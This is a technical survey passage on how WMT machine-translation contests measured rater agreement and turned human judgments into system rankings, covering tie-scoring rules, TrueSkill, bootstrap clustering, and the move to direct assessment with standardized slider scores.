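The instruction to rank translations "from best to worst" also didn't specify what the translations should be good for. Bojar and colleagues describe another evaluation of the 2010 English–Czech systems, in which people read short machine-translated texts and answered three yes/no questions about each. CU-TECTO came first. When a small group ranked translations of the same texts in the usual way, CU-TECTO was among the lowest-scoring systems. WMT's instructions allowed raters to judge translations either by how easily a reader could extract the facts or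 by overall impression, and these criteria might produce very different rankings.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Popović had several people mark errors in machine translations using different criteria: how much of the meaning survived, how understandable the text was, or an unspecified mixture of meaning and fluency. The kinds of disagreement changed with the criterion, and the results indicated that giving raters a clear definition of quality can improve agreement.

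*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) provides the best evidence that careful, qualified people can still disagree a great deal. Professional translators compared human translations of Chinese news with the output of a strong machine translation system. For adequacy, they saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that expressed its meaning better. For fluency, they saw only the translations and chose the better English. They judged both single sentences and whole documents, and could call a tie.

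| Judgment | Same label | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, single sentences | 45% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, whole documents | 55% | 0.32 |
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 0.14 |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 49% | 0.13 |

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. As a check, the researchers included some translations with most of their words shuffled into nonsense. They excluded one translator who did badly on these checks and recruited a replacement. Overall, raters failed to prefer the intact translation in only 1 of 40 document checks and 5 of 128 sentence checks, and they declared a tie in all six.

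Läubli and colleagues attributed the low agreement to machine translations good enough to be hard to distinguish from human work, particularly in single sentences, and to the lack of guidance for raters on how serious different errors were. The raters also varied widely in how often they declared ties. When judging the adequacy of 50 documents, one translator never declared a tie and another declared 15. For the fluency of documents, where κ was highest, all four translators declared between 8 and 18 ties each.

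## How a reliable ranking of systems can come from judgments that disagree

WMT first responded to low agreement by keeping the ranking task, collecting more comparisons and combining them better. This can work because a system's rank depends on how often it wins over thousands of sentences. A difference between systems can still appear in the totals even when raters disagree about most sentences.

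Suppose system A beats system B with probability 0.55 in every comparison, regardless of the sentence or rater, and there are no ties. Two raters who judge the same pair of translations then give the same answer with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Chance agreement is also 0.505, so κ is 0, which here means that one rater's answer for a sentence doesn't help predict another's.

The totals still favor A. After 100 comparisons, B is ahead through luck about 13% of the time. After 800, A has about 440 wins, give or take 14, and B is ahead only about once in 500 attempts. Researchers usually want more than a lead, though. They call a difference statistically significant if two equally good systems would produce such a large gap less than 5% of the time. With 800 comparisons, A's lead passes this test about 80% of the time. The number needed for the same 80% depends heavily on how much better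 A is:

| A's chance of winning each comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | about 200 |
| 0.55 | about 800 |
| 0.525 | about 3,100 |
| 0.51 | about 20,000 |

Conversely, if each of two systems is clearly better on half of the sentences, raters may agree perfectly on which translation of each sentence is better, yet no number of comparisons could rank one system above the other.

### Wins, ties and losses

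Real contests had ties and up to 25 systems, so WMT needed a rule for turning comparisons into scores. The official score from 2007 to 2011, called "≥ others", counted a tie as a success for both systems:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

*Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. Two different but equally good systems, A and B, each win a third of their comparisons and tie in another third, so both score 2/3 when ties count as wins. Adding a second copy of B raises B's score to 5/6 if B meets its copy as often as it meets A, because the two copies always tie. A's score stays at 2/3.

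Many WMT entrants used variations of the same software and trained it on the same data, so near-copies were common. In the 2010 English–Czech contest, the Moses-based system CU-BOJAR tied in about 21% of its comparisons. PC-TRANS, a commercial system that its makers had tuned by hand over many years, tied in about 13%. Which of the two came out ahead depended on the treatment of ties:

| Scoring rule | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
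|---|---|---|
| Wins and ties, out of all comparisons | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Wins, out of all comparisons | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Wins, out of comparisons without a tie | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Bojar and colleagues recommended the rule in the last row, wins divided by wins plus losses, in *A Grain of Salt*, and WMT adopted it in 2012. The two systems were level by that rule. But ignoring ties also discards information. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) point out in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that if raters nearly always call two systems equal, the ranking should reflect that.

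### Opponents on the same screen

Each screen showed the outputs of five randomly chosen systems, so some systems were compared with strong ones more often than others were. Lopez constructed an example with four systems, A to D, in which the better system wins every comparison. B is compared with A, the best system, three times and with C and D once each, so it wins two of its five comparisons (40%). C is compared with A and B once each and with D twice, so it wins two of four (50%). C therefore ranks above B, although B beat C.

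The hidden reference translations were harder to beat than any system. In the 2010 English–German contest, systems that were shown alongside the reference more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.43). But the correlation across all language pairs was only −0.11, and for Spanish to English it was positive, so the effect was probably small in most contests. The organizers removed the references from the ranking task in 2012.

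The old rule against judging one's own system caused a less obvious problem. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) explains that when the team behind a strong system did a lot of judging, that system was left out of the comparisons the team judged. Its competitors were compared with weaker systems instead, so their scores gradually rose. Raters had noticed this a few years earlier, when WMT showed the rankings live during the evaluation. By 2012 the organizers had dropped the rule.

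A score called expected wins corrects for uneven opponents. It first works out a system's share of wins against each opponent separately, ignoring ties, and then averages the shares:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\text{wins of } i \text{ over } j}{\text{wins of } i \text{ over } j + \text{wins of } j \text{ over } i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems. The result is the chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In Lopez's example, B now scores 67% and C scores 33%. (Direct assessment later avoided the problem by having raters score one translation at a time and averaging their standardized scores.)

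*Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) tested how much the correction mattered by simulating contests in which the true order was known. Koehn gave 15 systems different average qualities, added random variation to each translation, and drew rankings of five systems at a time. With 10,000 comparisons, expected wins put 13.1% of the pairs of systems in the wrong order, and the simpler rule of wins divided by wins plus losses put 13.2%. With 50,000, both rules got 6.4% wrong. So luck in the draw mattered very little when WMT drew the opponents at random. The correction is more useful when the draw is uneven, as it was under the ban on judging one's own system. WMT used expected wins in 2013.

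### Orderings that contradict themselves

Lopez had a more basic objection to all these scores. For 25 contests from 2010 and 2011, he checked which system in each pair won most of their comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranking can agree with all three results. Only nine contests had no such cycles, and eight of those had just two to eight systems. Lopez called this "a strong inconsistency in the data" and urged readers to treat the published rankings with skepticism.

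But cycles can arise even when each rater is consistent. If three systems are equally good, the winner of each pairing is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The worst case in Lopez's data, French to English in 2010, had 24 systems and only about 28 comparisons per pair. Even the best ranking contradicted the majority in 24 pairs, but none of those majorities was larger than six votes, and 11 were a single vote. Most of these cycles could easily have come from collecting too few comparisons of similar systems.

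Lopez proposed choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, counting each majority it contradicts by the size of that majority. Over all 25 contests, his rankings contradicted 396 votes, while three win-based scores contradicted between 979 and 1,215. His method is designed to minimize this count, so the lower total isn't strong evidence for it. In Koehn's simulation, where the true order was known, Lopez's method misordered 17.6% of pairs with 10,000 comparisons, compared with about 13% for the win-based scores.

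The likely reason is that Lopez's method relies on the direct results between two systems and ignores their results against other systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues give an example in which A beats B by 100 to 0 and C by 60 to 40, while B and C split their comparisons evenly. Lopez's method gives no basis for ranking C above B, although C did far better against A. In the 2012 English–German contest, his method put a system called RBMT-4 first because it beat ONLINE-B by 45% to 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The win-based scores put ONLINE-B first and RBMT-4 third.

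### Choosing a method by its predictions

By 2012 WMT had published five different rankings for English to German, and researchers had no agreed way to choose among them. Hopkins and May proposed a test in which they held back some of the comparisons, fitted each ranking method to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the ones they had held back.

They also proposed a model of what happens in a single comparison. Each system has an average ability, and the quality of its translations varies around that average. The rater perceives each translation's quality with some random error and declares a tie if the two perceived qualities differ by less than a threshold. In their example, one translation has a quality of 0.2, which the rater perceives as 0.35, and the other has a quality of −0.3, which the rater perceives as −0.42. The perceived gap of 0.77 exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the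 rater prefers the first. The model is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models.

On the 2010 and 2011 data, this model predicted better than the simpler methods. On the 2012 data, which had no references, averages of win rates did about as well. The model's advantage was clearer when the raters were unreliable. In 2010, crowd workers agreed with one another in only 46.6% of comparisons, far less often than the researchers did. The model predicted the researchers' judgments almost as well when it was fitted to the crowd workers' unfiltered comparisons as a simpler method did when fitted to the researchers' own. The crowd workers' errors must therefore have been largely random, because a strong shared preference for the wrong systems would have made the predictions much worse.

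Sakaguchi and colleagues applied the same test to TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft researchers had developed to rate players of online games on Xbox Live. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each system: an estimate of its ability, $\mu$, and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma^2$. All systems start with the same values, and each comparison updates them. If A beats B, the new estimates are

$$\mu_A \leftarrow \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_B \leftarrow \mu_B - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v, \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2.$$

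The constant $\beta$ sets how much luck a single comparison involves. The factor $v$ measures how surprising the result was:

$$v = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B - \varepsilon}{c},$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, $\Phi$ is the area under that curve to the left of $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin for a tie. If A was already the clear favorite, with $z = 1$, then $v$ is 0.29 and the estimates barely move. If A was the underdog, with $z = -1$, then $v$ is 1.53, about five times as much. A tie moves the two estimates closer together. Each comparison also reduces both uncertainties, so later results move the estimates less than early ones. This takes care of the opponent effect, because a loss to a much stronger system costs very little.

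The original TrueSkill gives more weight to recent games because players improve. A translation system doesn't change during a contest, so Sakaguchi and colleagues adjusted the settings to make the order of judgments matter less.

On the 2013 data, TrueSkill fitted to 400 comparisons correctly predicted 47.9% of the held-back judgments, compared with 46.5% for expected wins. With 6,400 comparisons, TrueSkill predicted 49.5% and expected wins 48.7%, so the choice of method mattered less as the data grew. WMT used TrueSkill for the official rankings from 2014.

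### Rank ranges and clusters

A ranked list can make tiny differences look real. Hopkins and May reanalyzed the 2011 English–Czech contest, where Lopez had objected that CU-MARECEK beat every other system but placed only third in the official scores. They found the top three systems so close in ability that any order among them was essentially arbitrary.

From 2013, WMT therefore reported which systems it could tell apart, using a procedure that Koehn had proposed. The organizers drew comparisons at random from those they had collected, with repeats allowed, until they had a new data set of the same size. They ranked the systems on this data set and repeated the process 1,000 times, a technique called bootstrap resampling. For each system, they discarded the 25 best and 25 worst ranks and took the range of the rest. They then grouped systems with overlapping ranges into clusters and treated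 the systems in each cluster as tied.

In the 2016 Russian–English results, Bojar and colleagues list the top cluster as follows:

| System | Score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|
| AMU-UEDIN | 0.45 | 1–2 |
| ONLINE-G | 0.43 | 1–3 |
| NRC | 0.33 | 2–4 |
| ONLINE-B | 0.25 | 3–5 |
| UEDIN-NMT | 0.16 | 4–5 |

All five officially tied for first place. But the ranges of AMU-UEDIN and UEDIN-NMT don't overlap, so these two can be told apart from the data. They share a cluster only because the systems between them form a chain of overlapping ranges.

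Resampling single comparisons treats them as independent, although ten of them may come from one ranking. Koehn's simulation included this dependence, and the true rank fell outside the range only 2% to 3.4% of the time, within the 5% that the method allows. But the simulation left out differences between raters. If a few people with unusual standards supply a large share of the judgments, the ranges are too narrow.

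### The cost in comparisons

Koehn also used his simulation to estimate how many comparisons a contest needs. This table shows the number required to find a significant difference in 80% of the pairs of systems, with a typical amount of variation in translation quality:

| Systems | Pairs of systems | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 28 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 40,000 |
| 12 | 66 | 60,000 |
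| 15 | 105 | 80,000 |

The number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the number of pairs, and so with the square of the number of systems. The last few pairs to be separated need the most comparisons because their systems are the most similar. With 15 systems, separating 90% of the pairs takes about 350,000 comparisons. WMT collected only 10,000 to 20,000 for most contests in 2012, and Koehn advised collecting two or three times as many.

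The organizers went much further the next year, with the help of paid crowd workers:

| Year | Entries | Comparisons | Comparisons per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 133 | 63,045 | 474 |
| 2012 | 103 | 101,969 | 990 |
| 2013 | 148 | 942,840 | 6,371 |
| 2014 | 110 | 328,830 | 2,989 |
| 2015 | 131 | 542,732 | 4,143 |
| 2016 | 138 | 569,287 | 4,125 |

(The count for 2012 seems to leave out ties, since that year's rankings would make about 123,000 pairs.)

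WMT collected nine times as many comparisons in 2016 as in 2011, but all the growth after 2014 came from merging identical outputs. Without the extra comparisons this produced, the totals for 2015 and 2016 were both lower than the total for 2014, according to WMT's slides. The 2016 evaluation still took 939 hours of work, compared with 336 usable hours in 2012.

TrueSkill could save some of this effort. Comparing the best system with the worst again adds little information, so Sakaguchi and colleagues used the current estimates to favor comparisons between closely matched systems. For French to English in 2013, they obtained reasonable clusters of the 13 systems from 25,000 comparisons, while the official results had used about 80,000. The order of the systems was already the same after 1,000. WMT adopted TrueSkill for computing the ranking, but in 2016 it still chose the systems on each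 screen at random.

### Shared bias and single sentences

More comparisons reduce random error, but they can't remove a bias the raters share. Suppose the intended readers would prefer B's translations 52% of the time, but the raters care more about smooth grammar and prefer A's 55% of the time. With enough comparisons, the ranking will almost certainly put A first. Hopkins and May therefore define a system's ability only relative to a particular population of judges and kind of text. Lawyers and casual web users may need different things from a translation, and a ranking by translation researchers on news articles can't show what either group would prefer.

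Differences between raters' preferences average out only over many raters. If people's individual chances of preferring A vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of ten raters will typically be off by about 0.03, however many sentences each rater judges. With 100 raters who do equal amounts of work, the error falls to 0.01. But WMT's raters did very unequal amounts of work. In 2016, the most active rater contributed 99 of the 939 hours.

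The totals are also a poor guide to which system did better on any single sentence. The methods that Sakaguchi and colleagues tested used only the identities of the two systems being compared, so they made the same prediction for every sentence. Even the best possible method of this kind, which always chooses the most common result for each pair of systems, would have predicted only 52.5% of the judgments, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three possible answers.

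Automatic metrics showed a similar gap in 2012 between ranking systems and comparing individual translations. For translation into English, the METEOR metric's ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.83 with the raters' ranking. For pairs of translations of the same sentence, the correlation was only 0.25, which means METEOR scored the raters' preferred translation higher about 62% of the time. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, and some of METEOR's apparent mistakes were probably the raters' own inconsistencies. WMT could tolerate those inconsistencies when it ranked systems, but a reward model has to learn from the individual judgments that contain them.

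## Direct assessment and the standardization of raters' scores

TrueSkill and the other ways of combining comparisons took the rankings as given. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues wanted to replace the ranking task. They thought the problem stemmed from raters recording only which translation was better, and not by how much.

Suppose raters compare systems A and B on ten sentences, scoring each translation out of 100. A scores 5 points higher than B on six sentences and 30 points lower on the other four. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is 9 points lower. The ranking would put A first, although most users would probably prefer B. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* that rankings can't show whether the winner is far ahead of the other systems,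 or whether it would rank lower if its worst translations counted for more.

Graham and colleagues also objected to judging raters by their agreement with experts. WMT had screened its crowd workers this way in 2013, although the researchers it used as experts often disagreed with each other. Graham and colleagues let each rater use a personal standard, as long as the rater applied it consistently.

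### One translation and a slider

In direct assessment, the rater sees a reference translation in gray type and a single machine translation below it in black. The rater moves a slider to show how much they agree that the machine translation conveys what the reference means. The slider starts in the middle and has marks at the quarter points but no numbers. The software records its position as a score from 0 to 100. Raters can't return to a translation once they have scored it.

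Showing raters one translation at a time prevents other translations from influencing its score. In a ranking of five, an average translation looks worse next to four good ones. Scoring translations separately also removes the advantage that some systems had in WMT's rankings because they happened to be compared with weaker systems.

The rater doesn't see the source sentence. Graham and colleagues argued that few people know both languages really well, and that raters who see a reference may rely on it and barely read the source. Without the source, anyone who reads the target language well can do the task, which made it suitable for crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers didn't tell the workers that a machine had produced the translations, and they displayed the text as an image to make it harder for bots to read.

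In a separate task, raters scored fluency by how far they agreed that the text was fluent English (or Spanish, for translations into Spanish), without seeing a reference translation. Fluency scores alone can't rank systems, since a fluent translation can be unrelated to the source. Graham and colleagues used fluency scores to separate systems whose adequacy scores didn't differ significantly.

Direct assessment was partly a return to an old method, because WMT had used five-point adequacy and fluency scales until it dropped them in 2008. Each point on those scales had a verbal label, and Graham and colleagues cited evidence that the wording of such labels affects people's ratings. With the new slider, raters only have to indicate how much they agree with a statement.

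Scores also made it possible to compare systems from different years, which WMT's rankings couldn't do because they only compared systems within the same contest. In the 2014 paper, Graham and colleagues had crowd workers rate the best systems of 2007 and 2012 for seven language directions. The 2012 test sentences might have been harder, so the workers also rated one current system's translations of both test sets. If that system scored 60 on the older sentences and 55 on the newer ones, for example, the researchers would add 5 points to the gain from the 2007 system to the 2012 one. They estimated an average improvement of 10 points in five years.

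### Checking raters with damaged translations

Kappa needs separate categories, and it treats scores of 71 and 74 as a disagreement just like scores of 10 and 90. Even a careful rater will rarely put the slider in exactly the same place twice. Graham and colleagues therefore needed another way to identify unreliable raters, and they built it into the batches of 100 translations that each rater had to complete:

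| Item in a batch | Number |
|---|---|
| Machine translations | 70 |
| Exact repeats of ten of them | 10 |
| Damaged versions of another ten | 10 |
| Reference translations of the same sentences as a further ten | 10 |

At least 40 other translations come between an item and its repeat or damaged version, so the rater is unlikely to remember the first score.

For the adequacy task, the researchers damaged translations by deleting consecutive words. In early tests, deleting two words from a long, poor translation often made little difference, so they deleted more words from longer translations. A translation of four or five words lost two words, one of 16 to 20 words lost five, and anything longer lost about a fifth of its words. For the fluency task, they copied two words and inserted them elsewhere in the sentence.

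A reliable rater's scores should drop more when a translation is damaged than they vary when the same translation is repeated. The researchers checked this for each rater with a rank-sum test, which ranks two sets of numbers together and tests whether one set tends to be higher. They discarded all of a rater's scores unless the drops for damaged translations were significantly larger than the differences between repeats (p < 0.05). A rater who gives every translation about 90 fails, because the damaged ones also get about 90. The test also catches most raters who score at random, since they have only about a 5% chance of passing.

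A consistently harsh rater can easily pass the check, as the researchers intended, but so can a rater with a bad standard. Someone who gave longer translations higher scores would mark down every translation with missing words and score repeats consistently. The damage is also severe, with a 20-word translation losing a quarter of its words, so a rater who notices it may still be unable to tell which of two reasonably good translations is better.

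Careful raters can also fail the test. A rater who completes one batch scores only ten damaged pairs, and a few erratic scores may be enough to hide a real difference. Graham and colleagues acknowledged this, so they didn't use the test to decide whom to pay. They refused payment only when they were sure that a worker had been extremely careless or had automated the task. Of 543 Spanish–English adequacy batches, they paid for 410 and used 192.

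The pay was low, at $0.90 for an adequacy batch and $0.50 for a fluency batch. The adequacy raters who passed averaged 25.5 seconds per translation, so they earned about $1.27 an hour. The researchers reported that offering $1 or more per batch attracted many more people who did poor work.

### How standardization works

Even reliable raters use the slider differently. One may rarely go below 60, while another uses the whole scale. To make their scores comparable, Graham and colleagues converted each raw score $x$ from rater $r$ into a z-score:

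$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}_r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{x}_r$ and $s_r$ are the average and standard deviation of all the scores that rater gave. A z-score of 1 means that the translation scored one standard deviation above the rater's average. A system's final score is the average of the z-scores for its translations.

Suppose a lenient rater and a harsh rater score the same four translations:

| Translation | Lenient rater | Harsh rater | z-score from either rater |
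|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 70 | 1.34 |
| Second | 80 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Third | 70 | 30 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 60 | 10 | −1.34 |

The lenient rater's scores average 75 with a standard deviation of 11.2, and the harsh rater's average 40 with a standard deviation of 22.4. They never gave the same raw score, but their z-scores are identical. Without standardization, the harsh rater would have twice as much influence on the gaps between systems, because that rater uses more of the scale.

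The formula assumes that differences between raters' averages come from the raters. That goes wrong if they saw translations of different quality. Suppose two raters have exactly the same standards, but the first scores only systems A and B, and the second scores only C and D. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each rater scores equal numbers of translations from the two systems, and that all of a system's translations are equally good:

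| System | Rater | Raw score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 80 | 1 |
| B | First | 70 | −1 |
| C | Second | 60 | 1 |
| D | Second | 50 | −1 |

By z-score, C ties with A and beats B, although C's translations are 10 points worse than B's. The second rater's average was low because C and D were weak, but standardization corrected for it as if the rater had been harsh. The raw scores were right, and the correction made the ranking worse.

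Graham and colleagues guarded against this by filling each batch with roughly equal numbers of translations from every system. Chance still affects which sentences a rater gets. For a rater who gives 100 scores, this typically shifts the average by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which matters little once a system's score combines scores from many raters.

This balance also made standardization less necessary. If every rater scores every system equally often, a harsh rater lowers every system's average by the same amount and their order stays the same. In the replication of WMT's 2012 contest, the raw and standardized scores gave similar rankings. The clearest change for English to Spanish was that one system moved up two places. Its raw average was 60.4, and the two systems it caught or passed had 61.4 and 61.5. Graham and colleagues expected standardization to matter more when researchers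 combine scores from separate groups of raters and systems. But in that case, standardization can also remove a real difference between systems by treating it as a difference between raters.

### Repeating the 2012 contest

To test the whole method, Graham and colleagues collected new judgments of the systems from two of WMT's 2012 contests, 12 for Spanish to English and 11 for English to Spanish. Many raters failed the check with damaged translations:

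| Task | Raters | Raters who passed | Translations scored | Translations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English adequacy | 319 | 94 | 54,000 | 19,000 |
| Spanish–English fluency | 102 | 53 | 29,000 | 15,000 |
| English–Spanish adequacy | 45 | 21 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| English–Spanish fluency | 37 | 21 | 33,000 | 21,000 |

The order of the systems was similar to WMT's, with a few exceptions. In WMT's Spanish–English data, the system the paper calls D was significantly ahead of the one it calls B. The new scores showed no significant difference in adequacy, and B was ahead in fluency. For English to Spanish, the new data didn't support three of the differences WMT had found. However, the same system was now the outright winner in both directions, which WMT's comparisons couldn't establish.

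The researchers then limited their data to the number of judgments in WMT's official results, 475 per system for Spanish to English and 670 for English to Spanish. This table shows the share of system pairs with a significant difference:

| Contest | Pairs of systems | Ranking, p < 0.05 | Direct assessment, p < 0.05 | Ranking, p < 0.01 | Direct assessment, p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English | 66 | 19.7% | 69.7% | 6.1% | 56.1% |
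| English–Spanish | 55 | 16.4% | 65.5% | 5.5% | 52.7% |

For Spanish to English, direct assessment separated 46 of the 66 system pairs, while ranking separated 13. This large difference does not by itself show that individual scores were more reliable than individual comparisons.

Part of the advantage is arithmetic. Suppose the z-scores for each system have a standard deviation of 1, and A's average is 0.18 higher than B's. A randomly chosen translation by A then outscores one by B about 55% of the time. Researchers would need about 500 scores for each system to have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant. If they used direct comparisons and A won 55% of them, they would need about 800 comparisons, so comparing two systems takes a similar amount of data with either method.

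Scoring 12 systems 500 times each takes 6,000 scores, and every system's scores count in all 11 of its pairings. A comparison between A and B gives no direct evidence about A and C, so testing all 66 pairs to the same standard would take 52,800 comparisons. In their slides for the 2015 workshop, WMT organizers Bojar and colleagues announced a pilot of direct evaluation and listed as one potential advantage that the work would grow in proportion to the number of systems, not its square.

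The choice of significance test made this difference matter more. Graham and colleagues used the rank-sum test for the scores. They couldn't apply it to WMT's comparisons, so they used a sign test, which counts how often one system beat the other. Each system had 475 comparisons, which left an average of at most 86 for any one pair. A method such as TrueSkill also uses the two systems' results against other systems, and would probably have separated more pairs from the same data.

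It is also unclear whether equal numbers of judgments meant equal work. Graham and colleagues assumed that a rater reads each of the five translations twice to produce ten comparisons, which is as much reading as scoring ten translations once. They estimated that ranking takes 50.9 seconds per translation, about twice as long as scoring adequacy, so ten comparisons would take as long as ten scores, a little over four minutes. But WMT's totals for 2012 (336 hours for about 12,300 rankings) suggest that ranking took only about 20 seconds per translation. At that speed, raters could have made roughly two and a half times as many comparisons in the same time.

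Even so, extra comparisons alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. WMT also published a larger, unfiltered set of comparisons, which averaged 1,633 per system for Spanish to English. The full set of new scores, with about 1,280 per system for adequacy and 1,013 for fluency, still separated more pairs of systems. The replication is good evidence that direct assessment can separate systems efficiently, and that paid workers can do the scoring if researchers discard enough of their work. The replication cost about $40 per system for each scale and translation direction.

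### The 2016 trial and the change of method

In 2016, WMT ran direct assessment alongside its official ranking for seven language directions, six of them into English. Bojar and colleagues collected 341,520 adequacy scores from 1,307 crowd workers. To check the workers' reliability, they now damaged translations by replacing a run of words with a random phrase from elsewhere in the reference texts, which would be harder to detect from length alone. After the check, 735 workers and 168,000 adequacy scores (49.2%) remained. They kept 43.7% of the fluency scores.

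They then compared the systems' average adequacy scores with their official TrueSkill scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gaps between systems had the same proportions by both methods. The table also gives the inter-rater κ for the official ranking of each direction:

| Direction | Correlation between the methods | κ for ranking | Adequacy scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.997 | 0.244 | 56.0% |
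| Finnish–English | 0.996 | 0.293 | 47.7% |
| Turkish–English | 0.988 | 0.322 | 37.8% |
| English–Russian | 0.975 | 0.340 | 41.7% |
| German–English | 0.964 | 0.475 | 49.1% |
| Russian–English | 0.961 | 0.339 | 57.0% |
| Romanian–English | 0.920 | 0.379 | 57.3% |

The two methods agreed most closely on Czech to English, where the official raters had agreed least with one another. This is partly because the Czech–English trial left out the six similar systems from the tuning side contest, which had made the ranking task harder. But across all seven directions, there is no sign that the official ranking differed more from direct assessment when κ was low. Different people using a different method reproduced the official results quite well, which supports the view that thousands of inconsistent comparisons can still produce a reliable ranking of systems.

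A few very weak systems make the correlations look better. In the Russian–English contest, ONLINE-F was far behind the other nine systems by both methods, and without it the correlation between the published scores falls to about 0.78. For Czech to English, the correlation is still about 0.98 without the weakest system.

Some of the remaining differences probably arose because raters judged different things in the two tasks. PROMT's rule-based system was ninth of ten in the official Russian–English ranking but fifth in adequacy. It was also ninth in fluency, so raters in the ranking task, who were free to consider everything, may have marked it down for clumsy English. The University of Edinburgh's neural system had the highest fluency score but was sixth in adequacy.

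The trial didn't repeat the large gain in significant differences from the 2012 replication. Graham's slides for the 2016 conference, *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016), report that direct assessment found "almost" as many as ranking did. She called the comparison unfair because WMT had merged identical outputs in the ranking data, which raised the total number of comparisons by 75%, but hadn't done the same for the direct assessment scores. The trial therefore can't show which method finds more significant differences from the same number of judgments.

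The organizers had practical reasons to switch anyway. Under ranking, each team had to judge 100 batches per system, which took about eight hours. Graham estimated that direct assessment might need 500 translations per system, which would take about two and a half hours. Ranking took 20 seconds per translation and scoring took 18, so nearly all the time saved would come from judging 500 translations instead of 1,500.

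That estimate was rather optimistic for crowd workers. If half of them fail the check, collecting 500 usable scores takes about five hours of paid work. Graham also noted that some contests might need more than 500, and the trial had kept an average of 2,666 adequacy scores per system. But crowd workers could rate all the translations into English, which would save the researchers time. Mechanical Turk didn't have enough suitable workers for translations out of English, except those into Russian, so the participating teams would still have to rate the rest.

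*Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) reports that direct assessment replaced relative ranking as the official method for WMT's news translation contests in 2017. Researchers and crowd workers supplied scores in 14 language directions. WMT also dropped its limit on sentence length, since raters no longer had to keep five translations in mind.

### Whether raters agreed more

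Researchers often present direct assessment as a remedy for low agreement. Koehn's (2024) lecture slides, *Machine Translation*, list the 100-point scale, standardization, and checks with repeated and damaged translations as ways to improve consistency. Each may help, but neither the 2012 replication nor the 2016 trial measured whether raters agreed with one another more than they had when ranking.

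Both studies left out κ because it doesn't suit a 100-point scale, though Graham and colleagues had experimented with κ in their 2013 pilot, *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. If two raters had scored the same pairs of translations, the researchers could still have checked how often the raters ordered each pair the same way, as WMT had done with its five-point scores in 2007. Krippendorff's α would also have worked, since it handles numerical scores.

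Even with such a figure, it would be hard to credit the scale, because so much changed between the official ranking and the trial in 2016:

| Feature | Relative ranking | Direct assessment trial |
|---|---|---|
| Translations on one screen | Up to five | One |
| Judgment | Ranks, with ties | Position on a slider |
| Text shown for comparison | Source and reference | Reference for adequacy, nothing for fluency |
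| Quality to judge | Overall | Adequacy and fluency separately |
| Raters | Researchers | Crowd workers |
| Raters removed by the damage check | None | 572 of 1,307 for adequacy |
| Longest sentences | 30 words | No limit |

According to WMT's slides on the 2016 metrics task, the organizers had planned to collect direct assessments from researchers too, but didn't. They could then have compared direct assessment with ranking using the same kind of raters. They could also have put damaged translations into the ranking task and removed raters who failed to rank them lower. Removing more than 40% of the raters might well have increased agreement on rankings too.

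The published self-consistency figures are weak evidence that raters gave the same translation a similar score twice. In the 2016 trial, 98% of the adequacy raters who passed the damage check also showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for repeated translations. But the test only detects a general shift up or down. A rater who scores two translations 20 and 80, and later 80 and 20, has reversed their judgment, but the average is 50 both times. Someone who clicked at random would also show no significant difference about 95% of the time.

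Standardization can't settle disagreements about which translation is better either. It subtracts the same number from all of a rater's scores and divides them by the same positive number, so their order never changes. If one rater prefers a smooth translation with a wrong word and another prefers a clumsy but accurate one, they will still disagree after standardization. It does remove the differences between harsh and lenient raters, and between those who use a wide or narrow part of the scale. These differences mattered much less in ranking, where raters only put translations in order, although strictness could still affect how often they declared a tie.

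The new instructions may have reduced real disagreement by asking only about meaning, which left raters less room to weigh grammar differently. Hiding the source also prevents disputes like the one over the FCC tunnel sentence, where the Czech reference contradicted the English source. If the six raters had seen only the reference, they would presumably all have marked the translations down. They would have agreed more but been wrong, because both systems had translated the English correctly. Dependence on the reference later became one of the main complaints about direct assessment.

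WMT got reliable scores for single translations by collecting more scores for each one. To test automatic metrics on individual sentences, Bojar, Graham and Kamran averaged 15 raters' scores for each translation. They cite earlier work showing that such averages are almost completely repeatable. Averaging can produce reliable scores even when individual raters agree only weakly. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of only 0.3, and their errors are independent, the averages of two separate groups of 15 will have a correlation of about 0.87. Such averages could also be used to train a reward model, but collecting 15 judgments per output is expensive.

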